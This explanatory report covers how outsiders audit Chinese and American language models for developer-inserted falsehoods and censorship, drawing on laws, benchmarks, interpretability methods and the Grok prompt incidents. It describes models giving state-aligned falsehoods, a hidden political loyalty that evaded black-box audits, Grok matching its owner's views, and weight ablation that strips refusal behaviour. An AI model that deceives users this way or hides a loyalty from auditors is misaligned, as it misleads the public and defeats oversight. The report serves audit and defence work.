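# Auditing Released Language Models for Inserted Falsehoods and Censorship

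## What counts as an inserted falsehood, and where it can sit in a system

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting how a passage continues, using patterns learned from an enormous body of text. Companies release these models as online services, as open-weight models, or as both. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the billions of numbers, also called weights, that training sets) anyone can download, run and inspect. Either way, the company can shape the model's answers on a few chosen subjects without changing the rest, and a government with power over the company can require it to, as Chinese law does. In an audit for inserted falsehoods and censorship, outsiders try to find out whether a company has done this.

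Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a typical case. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked the 32-billion-parameter version how policies in Xinjiang had reportedly affected Uyghur cultural traditions. The model replied that the Chinese government had "always been committed to protecting and promoting" them, then discussed traditional festivals. When asked repeatedly about Uyghurs, Qwen3 usually gave false answers but occasionally gave a truthful one.

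The false reply is fluent and on topic, and it contains no refusal. An auditor who sees only this reply cannot tell from its wording that it is false, whether the model could have given a better answer, or whether anyone at Alibaba intended it. The model's occasional true answers show that it contains the facts, but only to an auditor who asked many times and already knew enough to recognise the truth. Even then, they don't show what caused the false replies.

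### Definitions

From here on, "inserted falsehood" means a false statement on a narrow topic that a model makes because its developer caused it to, and not through ordinary error. That cause is hard to establish. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) note in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* that outsiders often cannot assess intention at all, so they use "censorship" loosely, without requiring that anyone intended it. Their definition is sensible for counting answers but too weak for an accusation, which needs evidence of cause from somewhere other than the answers themselves.

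Hard censorship is a refusal, an error message or a canned denial in place of an answer. Noels and colleagues treat a denial as canned if the same wording is given in reply to many different questions. They assume that error messages and canned denials come from a separate filter, and that refusals whose wording varies come from the model's own training. This is reasonable, but a model can also memorize a stock sentence, so identical wording does not prove that a filter produced it.

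Soft censorship is an answer that leaves out or plays down key facts, such as a description of Joseph Stalin that omits the accusations of genocide. Noels and colleagues count a missing point as an omission if enough of the other models mention it, so their test would miss an omission common to all the models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark study on Taiwan's sovereignty, uses "soft" differently, for evasive or deflecting answers.

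Official framing is an answer that asserts a government's position as fact. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, call it "state-aligned framing". They give the example of a model that says the 1989 "Tank Man" photograph, of a man standing in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square, shows a military parade, or that detention facilities in Xinjiang are vocational training centres. A program that searches answers for refusal phrases would miss both. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, calls it "narrative steering" and grades it from 1, for neutral information, to 5, for answers that repeat Communist Party talking points and deny established facts, with refusals scored separately as 0.

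Official framing and inserted falsehood overlap but are different. Describing the Tank Man photograph as showing a parade is a falsehood that anyone can check. But the claim that Taiwan is part of China is one government's position in an ongoing dispute, and an auditor who marks it "false" takes a side. The auditor can fairly record instead that the model presents a contested claim as settled.

Three other things look much like insertion from the outside, and the most common is ordinary error. When asked about the family of the dissident Liu Xiaobo, Qwen3-32B variously named his wife as Zhang Lili, Wang Jie, Zhao Weigui and Zhu Yu. Her name is Liu Xia. A censor would have no use for four different wrong names, and the variation suggests that the model was guessing. Error is frequent enough to be the first suspicion. Of the 156,486 answers about political figures that Noels and colleagues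 kept, 8.8% were hallucinations (fluent inventions) and 3.3% were refusals. They set the hallucinations aside because they considered a provider unlikely to steer a model into hallucinating. That does little harm in a study of refusals, but an audit for inserted falsehoods that did the same would discard them along with the ordinary errors.

Inherited bias is a slant that a model picks up from its training text without the developer deciding to put it there. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that governments already influence models this way through the press they control. Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, to media that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates. These made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language documents. A model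 trained on that collection picks up the slant, wherever its developer is based. The state intended the slant when it wrote the articles, but the developer may never have noticed it.

Safety refusals also withhold information on purpose, but most people would not call it censorship, in the sense used here, when a model declines to explain how to build a bomb. The distinction depends on what counts as safety. Yang and colleagues point to ChineseSafe, a benchmark of 205,000 Chinese-language items that classifies political content as a safety issue. A developer who trains a model to pass such a test can truthfully describe the result as a safety measure. In practice, an outsider can distinguish the two by checking whether the refusal withholds instructions for doing harm or public facts about an event.

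### Where an insertion can sit

A chatbot is built from a series of components, and the developer can intervene at nearly every one, starting with the bulk training text. A developer can change what the model learns by filtering out documents about an event or adding many copies of a preferred account. The effect is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too.

Post-training follows the first pass over bulk text and shapes how a model answers. Staff or other models write examples of good replies or grade the model's attempts, and further training adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. A developer can use this stage to teach the model to refuse one subject, or to give an approved account of it, with little effect on how it handles other subjects. What the model learns here is also stored in the weights, and it can pass into derivative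 models, which are made from the original by further training, editing, compression or distillation (training a new model on the old one's outputs). *Bilingual Bias* cites earlier work finding that censorship in DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese open-weight model, carried over to models distilled from it.

A developer could also edit the weights directly, calculating which ones to change instead of training the model on more examples. On released Chinese models, this technique has been used for the opposite purpose, to remove censorship. Casademunt and colleagues tested copies of Qwen3 from which third parties had removed the pattern associated with refusing, followed by light training to repair the damage. The arithmetic does not limit the technique to removing censorship, and an edit that inserts censorship or falsehoods would stay in the model file just as one that removes them does.

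The system prompt is text containing standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Whoever runs the service can rewrite it in minutes. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, on May 14, 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI then promised to publish its system prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. A service's system prompt stays on the company's servers and does not come with the model's weights.

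An open-weight model can still come with a default system message in its chat template, a small file shipped with the model that turns a conversation into the exact format the model expects. Anyone can read the template on the model's public page, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* points out. According to Qwen's documentation, its models from Qwen3 on use no default system message, which rules this out as an explanation for the Uyghur answer. If the downloaded model still gives the official account, with no company server in between, the cause has to be in the weights.

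Many services also search the web and add the results to the model's input. A company that controls the search can drop some sources and favour others, and the model will then accurately summarise a skewed selection. The closest public case again involves Grok, which briefly censored certain sources in February 2025. According to Engadget, xAI blamed an unauthorised change that time too. Search tools are part of the service, so a downloaded model doesn't include them.

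The last part is the filter, which stays with the company, like the search tool. It is usually a separate program or a smaller model that checks the user's question, the reply, or both, and blocks whatever breaks the provider's rules. Google's Gemini shows that the filter is separate from the model. Noels and colleagues queried Gemini both with the adjustable safety filters off and with the default settings, which app users cannot change, and treated the two as different systems.

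An auditor who downloads a model and finds that it answers candidly has learned nothing about the prompt, search and filter of the public service of the same name. A refusal on the company's website may also be weak evidence about the weights.

### Withheld and altered knowledge

In this report, a model "knows" a fact if it will produce the fact under some conditions without the questioner having supplied it. Qwen3 occasionally answers questions about Uyghurs truthfully, so its usual answer is withheld knowledge. The training that taught it to give the official account did not erase the facts. In a model with altered knowledge, an auditor can find only the false account. The developer may have trained the model on that account so thoroughly that it replaced the truth, or may have kept the truth out of the pretraining text from the start.

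Which methods can work depends on whether the model still encodes the truth or has absorbed the falsehood. Elicitation, which means getting a model to state a fact it encodes but does not give when asked directly, can work only if the fact is there. Lie detectors look for a mismatch between what a model outputs and what it internally represents as true, so they will miss a falsehood the model has absorbed. In that case, the auditor has to check the model's answers against an outside source, or compare the model with an earlier version or a related model that never had the false training.

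Failure to elicit a fact does not prove that the developer altered it. The auditor may have used a poor prompt, or the model may never have been trained on the fact, which is common with small models.

### What an auditor can reach

Black-box access means an auditor can only send prompts and read replies, which is all that a closed commercial service normally allows. White-box access means the auditor can read and change a model's parameters and its internal activity. Open weights allow both in principle, though a model's size can make white-box methods impractical. Casademunt and colleagues ran their white-box methods on two Qwen3 models small enough for a single graphics processor, but not on DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 or the largest Qwen3.5, which were too big.

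A model's internal activity consists of activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Each layer turns one long list of these numbers into another. A feature is a pattern in these lists that corresponds to a recognisable concept or behaviour, such as "this is about Chinese politics" or "refuse". Model diffing compares the internals of two models to look for features that one has and the other lacks.

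A probe is a simple classifier that an auditor trains on a model's activations to detect a property. The auditor might run the model on two dozen politically sensitive questions and two dozen harmless ones, record the activations for each question as a list of numbers, and fit a formula that tells the two groups apart. Each list holds thousands of numbers, so some formula will nearly always separate so few examples. The probe is therefore evidence only if it also works on topics that the auditor left out of the fitting. Even then, it shows only that the model recognises a topic as sensitive, which a model with no censorship may also do. Frank distinguishes this recognition from routing, his term for the learned step from recognising a topic to answering, refusing or reciting the official line.

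To get at routing, the auditor has to intervene. Steering (no relation to Frank's "narrative steering") means adding or subtracting a feature's pattern during a run to see how the output changes. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) obtains the pattern by averaging the activations on sensitive prompts, averaging those on control prompts, and taking the difference; a multiplier sets the dose. Ablation removes a pattern from the activations or the weights to test what it causes. In Frank's version each list of activations h becomes

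h′ = h − α (h · v) v

where v is the pattern, scaled to length one, and h · v measures how much of it is present. At α = 1 the pattern is gone, and larger values push it past zero into reverse. If the refusals stop when the pattern goes, and removing an unrelated pattern of the same kind changes nothing, the auditor has evidence of cause inside the model. Who put the pattern there is still a separate question.

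### Why narrowness makes detection hard

Most auditors in this field so far are university groups and independent researchers, with some scientists from small companies. The study by Yang and colleagues has five authors, one of whom used a pseudonym. These auditors are outsiders who don't have the training data or the developer's instructions to its staff, and they have to choose what to ask the model.

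That choice matters because an insertion may affect only a narrow topic. *How Alignment Routes* describes a test in which a model refused nine of 120 prompts across 15 political categories. Eight of the nine refusals were on Tiananmen, where the model refused every prompt, although its overall refusal rate of 7.5% looks like mild caution. That test used only political prompts. If an auditor instead draws questions at random from a pool in which one in a thousand touches the affected topic, 500 questions would miss it about 60% of the time, and the auditor would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

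Even when an auditor asks about the right topic, a false answer is harder to spot than a refusal because it has to be checked against the facts. For thousands of answers, that usually means using an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output and may have blind spots of its own. Detection is harder still when the developer's aim is secret as well as narrow. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits missed a model's hidden loyalty to one politician when the auditor did not know which politician it was. Detection improved but stayed low when the auditor did know. Auditors of Chinese models have an advantage because they already know to ask about Tiananmen.

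## Laws, published instructions and developers' admissions

Repeated questioning can show that Qwen3 contains facts about Uyghurs that it rarely outputs, but not who wanted this. Laws, leaked instructions and developers' own statements sometimes reveal who did, and they are the best evidence of intent available to an outsider. They are much weaker evidence of effect, because a company may ignore a rule, comply only on paper, or comply in one product but not another. Most rules are also too general to explain any particular false sentence.

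### What Chinese law forbids

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of public virtues. The article forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security and interests, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same clause also forbids obscenity, "fake and harmful information", and the promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred. Another clause requires providers to make generated content more accurate, but the Measures contain no rule for accurate answers that harm the nation's image.

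The Measures don't mention Tiananmen, Xinjiang or any other specific subject. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through "model optimization training" and report to the authorities. Chinese law therefore explicitly calls for changes to the model itself, as well as filters around it.

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that only posted weights for foreigners to download could argue that the Measures do not apply to it. But most well-known Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China, and training a second, unrestricted model for export would cost money and bring legal risk. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that on release Chinese models have "some degree of political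 discipline built into the weights themselves". He gives this as background to a policy argument and reports no tests of his own.

### The filing test

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes public chatbots. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003 from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the details of the assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on November 1, 2025. Alibaba's cloud company, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Baidu and Huawei are among the new standard's listed drafters, so several of the companies whose models outsiders audit helped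 to write the standard.

Both texts list 31 risks. Eight come under violating the core socialist values and largely repeat Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as copyright, privacy and unreliable medical information. The developer builds three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each. The numbers are the same in both texts:

| Question bank | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
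|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

With the smallest samples, a model can still pass if it gives 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, or if it answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. The refusal bank covers only the political and discrimination risks, with at least 20 questions on each. Developers also need a library of at least 10,000 blocked or suspect keywords, including 200 or more for each political risk, and are supposed to update it weekly.

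The bank of questions that a model should answer is the most useful to an auditor. It must include questions on China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". A model fails if it refuses more than 5% of the questions, so a developer cannot pass by having it refuse everything about Chinese history. A candid answer may also fail if the assessor decides that it harms the nation's image. An answer that follows the official account avoids both problems, so the test favors official framing over refusal on any subject the developer has put in that bank. This fits the move from refusal to reframing that Yang and colleagues describe. It doesn't prove that the test caused the move, because users dislike refusals and developers therefore also have a commercial reason to reduce them.

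Both texts define "model-generated content" as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing. A filter that deletes bad answers before they reach the user should therefore not help a model pass the 90% test, which gives the developer a reason to change the weights. Anyone who later downloads those weights gets the changes too, including people outside China whom the Measures were never meant to protect.

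The rules for training data affect what a model knows more than what it withholds. A developer must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 training items must be clean. TC260 also barred developers from training on information that Chinese law blocks online and told them to guide the model towards "positive" content, but the 2025 standard requires neither. If Alibaba filtered its data as the rules specify, Qwen3's occasional truthful answers suggest that the filtering lets many forbidden facts through.

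### How a developer passes

The developer can run the assessment itself or hire an agency. Almost every developer runs its own tests, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the standard's May 2024 draft by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Under the 2024 text, the developer marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". If the assessment is done in-house, three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, sign the report.

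The regulator then runs its own tests. Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing described the process between April and June 2024 for Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Before launch, the company opens test accounts for the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. If officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials ask about political topics and President Xi Jinping. Nobody outside the regulator knows the full set of questions.

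Provincial offices often want more than the published minimum. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%, according to Bit Wise. The CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and reapply.

A filing is good evidence that the developer tried to make its model meet political requirements and that officials accepted the result, but it is poor evidence of how the model behaves today. The standard lets developers train a model on their own test questions, and it doesn't require attempts to trick the model into answering. A model can therefore pass and still give the forbidden facts when someone rewords a question. Bit Wise also reports an anonymous Beijing tech worker's claim that companies can conceal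 non-compliant training data from the regulator.

Each developer gives the regulator its keyword list, its question bank and its rules for the people who label training data. These are the best documents in the process, because together they would come close to a written statement of what the model should suppress. Auditors do not have them. Article 19 of the Measures requires officials to keep confidential any commercial and state secrets they learn of during assessments, so an outsider would need a leak or a cooperative developer to obtain the documents.

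### What changed in 2026

The content rules changed little in 2026, but enforcement and coverage grew. In April the CAC started a campaign against AI services that had failed to file, had weak content filters or had other faults. By early July it had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents and taken down nine open-source datasets, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest of AI regulation from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The totals don't separate political content from fraud, malware or missing labels, so they don't measure censorship. Huawei now checks for a filing before listing a generative AI app in its store.

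Filing has become routine. MLex (2026) reports that 748 services had filed by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists another 72 for March and April 2026. Separate rules for AI companions, which took effect on July 15, also include content requirements and safety assessments (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

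On the same day, the CAC announced that seven AI services that run on phones had completed their filings. The list in the Merits & Tree digest includes Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, so American and South Korean products go through the process too. The 2025 standard's section on such services requires a module on the device that checks generated text against a keyword library and updates the library whenever the phone goes online. Because the filter is on the device with the model, a researcher with the phone might be able to extract the keyword library. The CAC's announcement does not cover how any of the seven services answers political questions.

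### American purchasing rules and the deception proposal

The American rules concern purchasing and consumer protection. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay the cost of removing its system.

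The White House budget office followed with memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, a description of the model and its testing, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can ask for more, including information about system prompts, filters and tests for bias, but the guidance discourages it from demanding the model's weights. There is no national question bank or pass mark. Vendors comply mainly by producing documents, which could help auditors if agencies published them.

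Critics object that the order puts political pressure on content. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models, and lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts involved. A company that wants federal contracts can work out which answers will cause trouble. Defenders reply that the government, as a customer, may specify what it buys, that vendors can keep their judgments if they disclose them, and that a company that refuses loses a sale but can still operate. That last point does distinguish the order from China's rules, under which an unfiled public chatbot is illegal. But the defence doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that sells one model to everybody may change it for everybody to please a large buyer. Only a comparison of versions from before and after the order, or a company's internal records, could show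 whether any has done so.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, released its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The proposal would treat it as possible deception when a company steers a model's output against consumers' reasonable expectations without telling them. Its main target is state law. In the press release, the FTC (2026) argued that Colorado's AI act appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to serve the state's ideological aims. Commissioners approved the proposal 2–0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), and took comments until July 31.

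The FTC's theory is close to the definition of an inserted falsehood. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says that the proposal concerns deliberate design choices and that hallucinations alone would not break the law. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), disclosure would be a defence if it is repeated, clear and conspicuous. Unlike university groups, the FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents, so an investigation might produce direct evidence of intent.

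EFF (2026), a digital rights group, opposed the proposal. It argued that developers make subjective choices at every stage of building a model, so there is no "unaltered" version that the FTC could make them return to. It also argued that the First Amendment protects those choices, and that such a vague policy would let officials pressure companies informally. The first argument is a good one for contested questions, and it applies to auditors as much as to regulators. It is weaker for plain facts, such as what the Tank Man photograph shows.

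Russia has moved closer to the Chinese approach. On July 8, 2026, the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a bill that creates two official classes of large model, "sovereign" and "national". According to the Merits & Tree digest, which relies on China's Xinhua news agency, models in both classes must comply with Russian law and traditional values. The duties on developers start on March 1, 2027, so a slant in a Russian model released before then must have another source, unless its developer was preparing for them early.

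### Cases in which companies admitted something

In December 2023 Google announced that it would limit the election questions its chatbot would answer. In March 2024, before India's general election, it said that it was rolling out the limits on Gemini, citing an "abundance of caution". Gemini gave a stock reply that sent users to Google Search. This is hard censorship in the sense used here, although Google disclosed it and applied it to all parties. Google never published a list of the restricted questions, and the limits were broader than its announcement suggested. In early 2025 Gemini sometimes declined to name the sitting American president.

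In late November 2024, users discovered by accident that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They found that several other names had the same effect, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain and the Australian mayor Brian Hood. Hood had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it restored that name within days, but it did not fully explain the others. The names worked normally through OpenAI's API, so the block was almost certainly a filter in the ChatGPT product and not part of the model. Hood's threat suggests a legal motive, but OpenAI's statement does not confirm one.

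The clearest written instruction comes from the first Grok case. On February 23, 2025, users who asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on the social network X found an instruction in the model's displayed reasoning to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI, and Trump was then his political ally. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the line was real. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without approval, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out. Because a model can invent instructions when asked about them, outsiders needed his confirmation to be sure of the line's wording and location. They have only xAI's word that the employee acted alone.

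On May 14, 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and thousands of people saw it. xAI said that an unauthorised edit to Grok's instructions had caused the replies and broken its internal policies. It promised to add a review step for future edits and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock, but it didn't name the person responsible. Nobody had to look for the edit, because it affected replies on unrelated subjects. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

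All four cases involve American companies, and in each the block or instruction was, or very probably was, outside the model's weights. This is partly because prompts and filters are easier to discover. A prompt can leak word for word and a filter fails in the same way every time, while training leaves no text for a user to find. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often companies use training for the same purpose.

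### What a published system prompt proves

After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. An incriminating line in such a file is about the strongest evidence of intent an auditor can get, because the company wrote it and released it under its own name. A dated edit history also lets an auditor check whether a change in the model's answers follows a change in the prompt.

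In July 2025 the prompt file xAI published on GitHub contained a line instructing Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Grok posted antisemitic messages on July 8, and xAI deleted the line. A few days later xAI said that a code change upstream of the model had brought outdated instructions back into use for about 16 hours. A file on GitHub doesn't show what other software may add to a prompt before the model receives it. Published prompts may also be incomplete. Those for Claude in May 2025 left out the instructions for tools such as web search.

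A system prompt with nothing suspicious in it proves even less. In the same month, the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it search X for Musk's posts before answering. He found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. xAI said the model could identify xAI as its developer and had searched for the views of the company or its owner in order to match them. If that is right, the behavior came from training, and nobody wrote an instruction for it. xAI then added lines to the prompt to stop it.

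A clean published prompt therefore rules out an insertion only in the prompt itself, and only if the company runs the text it publishes, which an outsider would have to check separately. An insertion could still be in the weights, the search tool or the filter.

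## Putting the same political questions to many models

Outsiders rarely see a developer's list of what its model should suppress, so most audits start from the model's answers. The auditor asks several models, some of them under suspicion, the same political questions and looks for differences. This needs only black-box access, so it works on closed services as well as open-weight models.

### How a comparison works

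The auditor first chooses the questions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) drew 145 questions from three sources: events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's China reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. Every prompt begins "Please tell me about" and then names a person, event, law or organisation.

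The auditor next chooses which models to compare. Pan and Xu compared four from China (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five from the United States (two versions of Llama 2 and three of OpenAI's GPT models). The auditor also has to keep the route to each model fixed, because the route can affect whether a question is refused. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), a benchmark about company reports, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's own service refused 20 questions to its model Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". Kimi answered all of them when the same requests reached Moonshot's servers through a third-party proxy.

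A model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. Pan and Xu asked each model their 145 questions in 100 separate conversations, changing the order of the questions each time. This reliably shows how a model responds to those questions, but not how it responds to subjects that aren't on the list.

To grade the answers, Pan and Xu counted refusals using a list of typical phrases and a limit of 100 characters, measured the length of each answer, and marked an answer "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to include the facts that she is a journalist and was arrested.

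Finally, the auditor compares the models, using the reference models in place of an answer key. An answer key is hardly necessary for identifying refusals, but no authority has settled what a fair description of Xi Jinping must contain. For omissions and slant, the auditor therefore usually checks whether a model differs from the others. This comparison misses any slant that all the models share. If the American models omit a third of the important facts and the Chinese models omit half, it shows a gap of 17 points but not how much each group omits. A candid model could even look like the outlier if the other models share a slant.

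The reference models may share the slant of the model being audited. Fortune (2026) describes research in which Claude and GPT models answered the same political questions in Chinese and English. Raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. An auditor who uses those models as the reference in Chinese will therefore underestimate the slant of a Chinese model. Reference models also differ from one another. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 prominent people and found significant differences over progressive values even among the American models.

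### Refusals and omissions

When Pan and Xu asked political questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. These gaps are large enough that the exact choice of reference models hardly matters.

The accuracy figures are less clear-cut. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, against 6% to 10% for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were both at 8.3%, within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu count such fabrications as a signal of censorship. Any one of them looks like ordinary error, and only a rate above that of the American models is evidence of anything more. Answer length is a poor measure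 of censorship. Excluding refusals, ChatGLM's answers average 447 characters and GPT-4's fewer than 400, according to the study's supplement.

Chinese models might refuse more questions than American models because their training data differ, or because their developers have less money or different customers. To test this, Pan and Xu picked out 30 "less-sensitive" questions on subjects that people in China can discuss openly or on which the official account is well known, and checked that information was available on Baidu's censored search engine. The gap between the two countries' models was much smaller on these questions. A general weakness in Chinese models would have affected the less-sensitive questions as well as the others.

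The 30 questions cover sensitive subjects, including Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, Taiwan and the Great Chinese Famine. A model can give the official line on these subjects instead of refusing to answer. China's filing test penalises refusals on such subjects, so a low refusal rate on these questions doesn't show that the answers were candid.

ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four and was the only one whose version predated China's generative AI rules taking effect. Pan and Xu call this suggestive but note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the low rate. They do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

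Noels and colleagues' study was broader but examined China in less depth. They used answers from 14 systems about 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats, soldiers and political scientists, in as many of the six official UN languages as each system supports. The prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the person's name. Nine of the systems came from the United States, France and Israel, three from China and two from Russia.

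Refusals were often related to the provider's home country. The Russian systems, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about people born in China more often than questions about others, although their highest refusal rates by language were in Arabic. Gemini with its default filters refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues conclude that providers mainly censor for a domestic audience. This conclusion fits the Russian systems best, and many of the other systems showed no such pattern. A company worried about lawsuits or elections at home would also produce this pattern without any government involvement.

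Baidu's Wenxiaoyan shows why omissions should be counted separately from refusals. It seldom refused to describe Chinese figures, but it often left out things that other models mentioned. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out a crime, or a contribution or harm to human rights or development, that at least 80% of the models giving a valid description mentioned.

That threshold can miss an omission shared by all three Chinese models, which is what a national rule ought to produce. If all 14 systems describe someone and those three leave out the same crime, 11 of 14 mention it. That is 78.6%, too few for a consensus, so the test records no omission. It can still catch one Chinese model that omits more than the other two. Shared omissions may partly explain why there was a consensus about crimes for only 9 of the 57 people born in China. Noels and colleagues warn of the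 opposite error, that a mostly Western panel may overstate omissions by the other models, and the test can make both errors on different facts.

### Scoring what an answer asserts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, built a test to measure how much models' answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The test had 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI attached a set of these talking points, or "narrative flags", to the questions. A model's score is the average percentage of them that its answers agree with, as NIST explains in a later evaluation. If a question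 had five talking points and the answer agreed with two, that answer would score 40%.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, first released in September 2025, found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the weights locally, so the narratives came from the models and not from a filter on DeepSeek's service. The ratio alone does not show how common the narratives were in either group's answers. CAISI later expanded the question set and tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points and left out or contradicted the rest. In English, they agreed with 7%. These scores are not comparable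 with the earlier ones, but they give some idea of scale.

Under this definition, a model that refused every question would presumably agree with no talking points and score zero. Because the benchmark misses refusals and a count of refusals misses agreement with talking points, an auditor needs both numbers.

It is unclear whether CAISI's 2026 evaluations still include this test. NIST lists evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April, and of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The V4 Pro evaluation puts the best Chinese models about eight months behind the best American ones. The tests NIST describes for it cover software engineering, hacking exercises and science questions, so they measure capability rather than how a model answers questions about Xinjiang.

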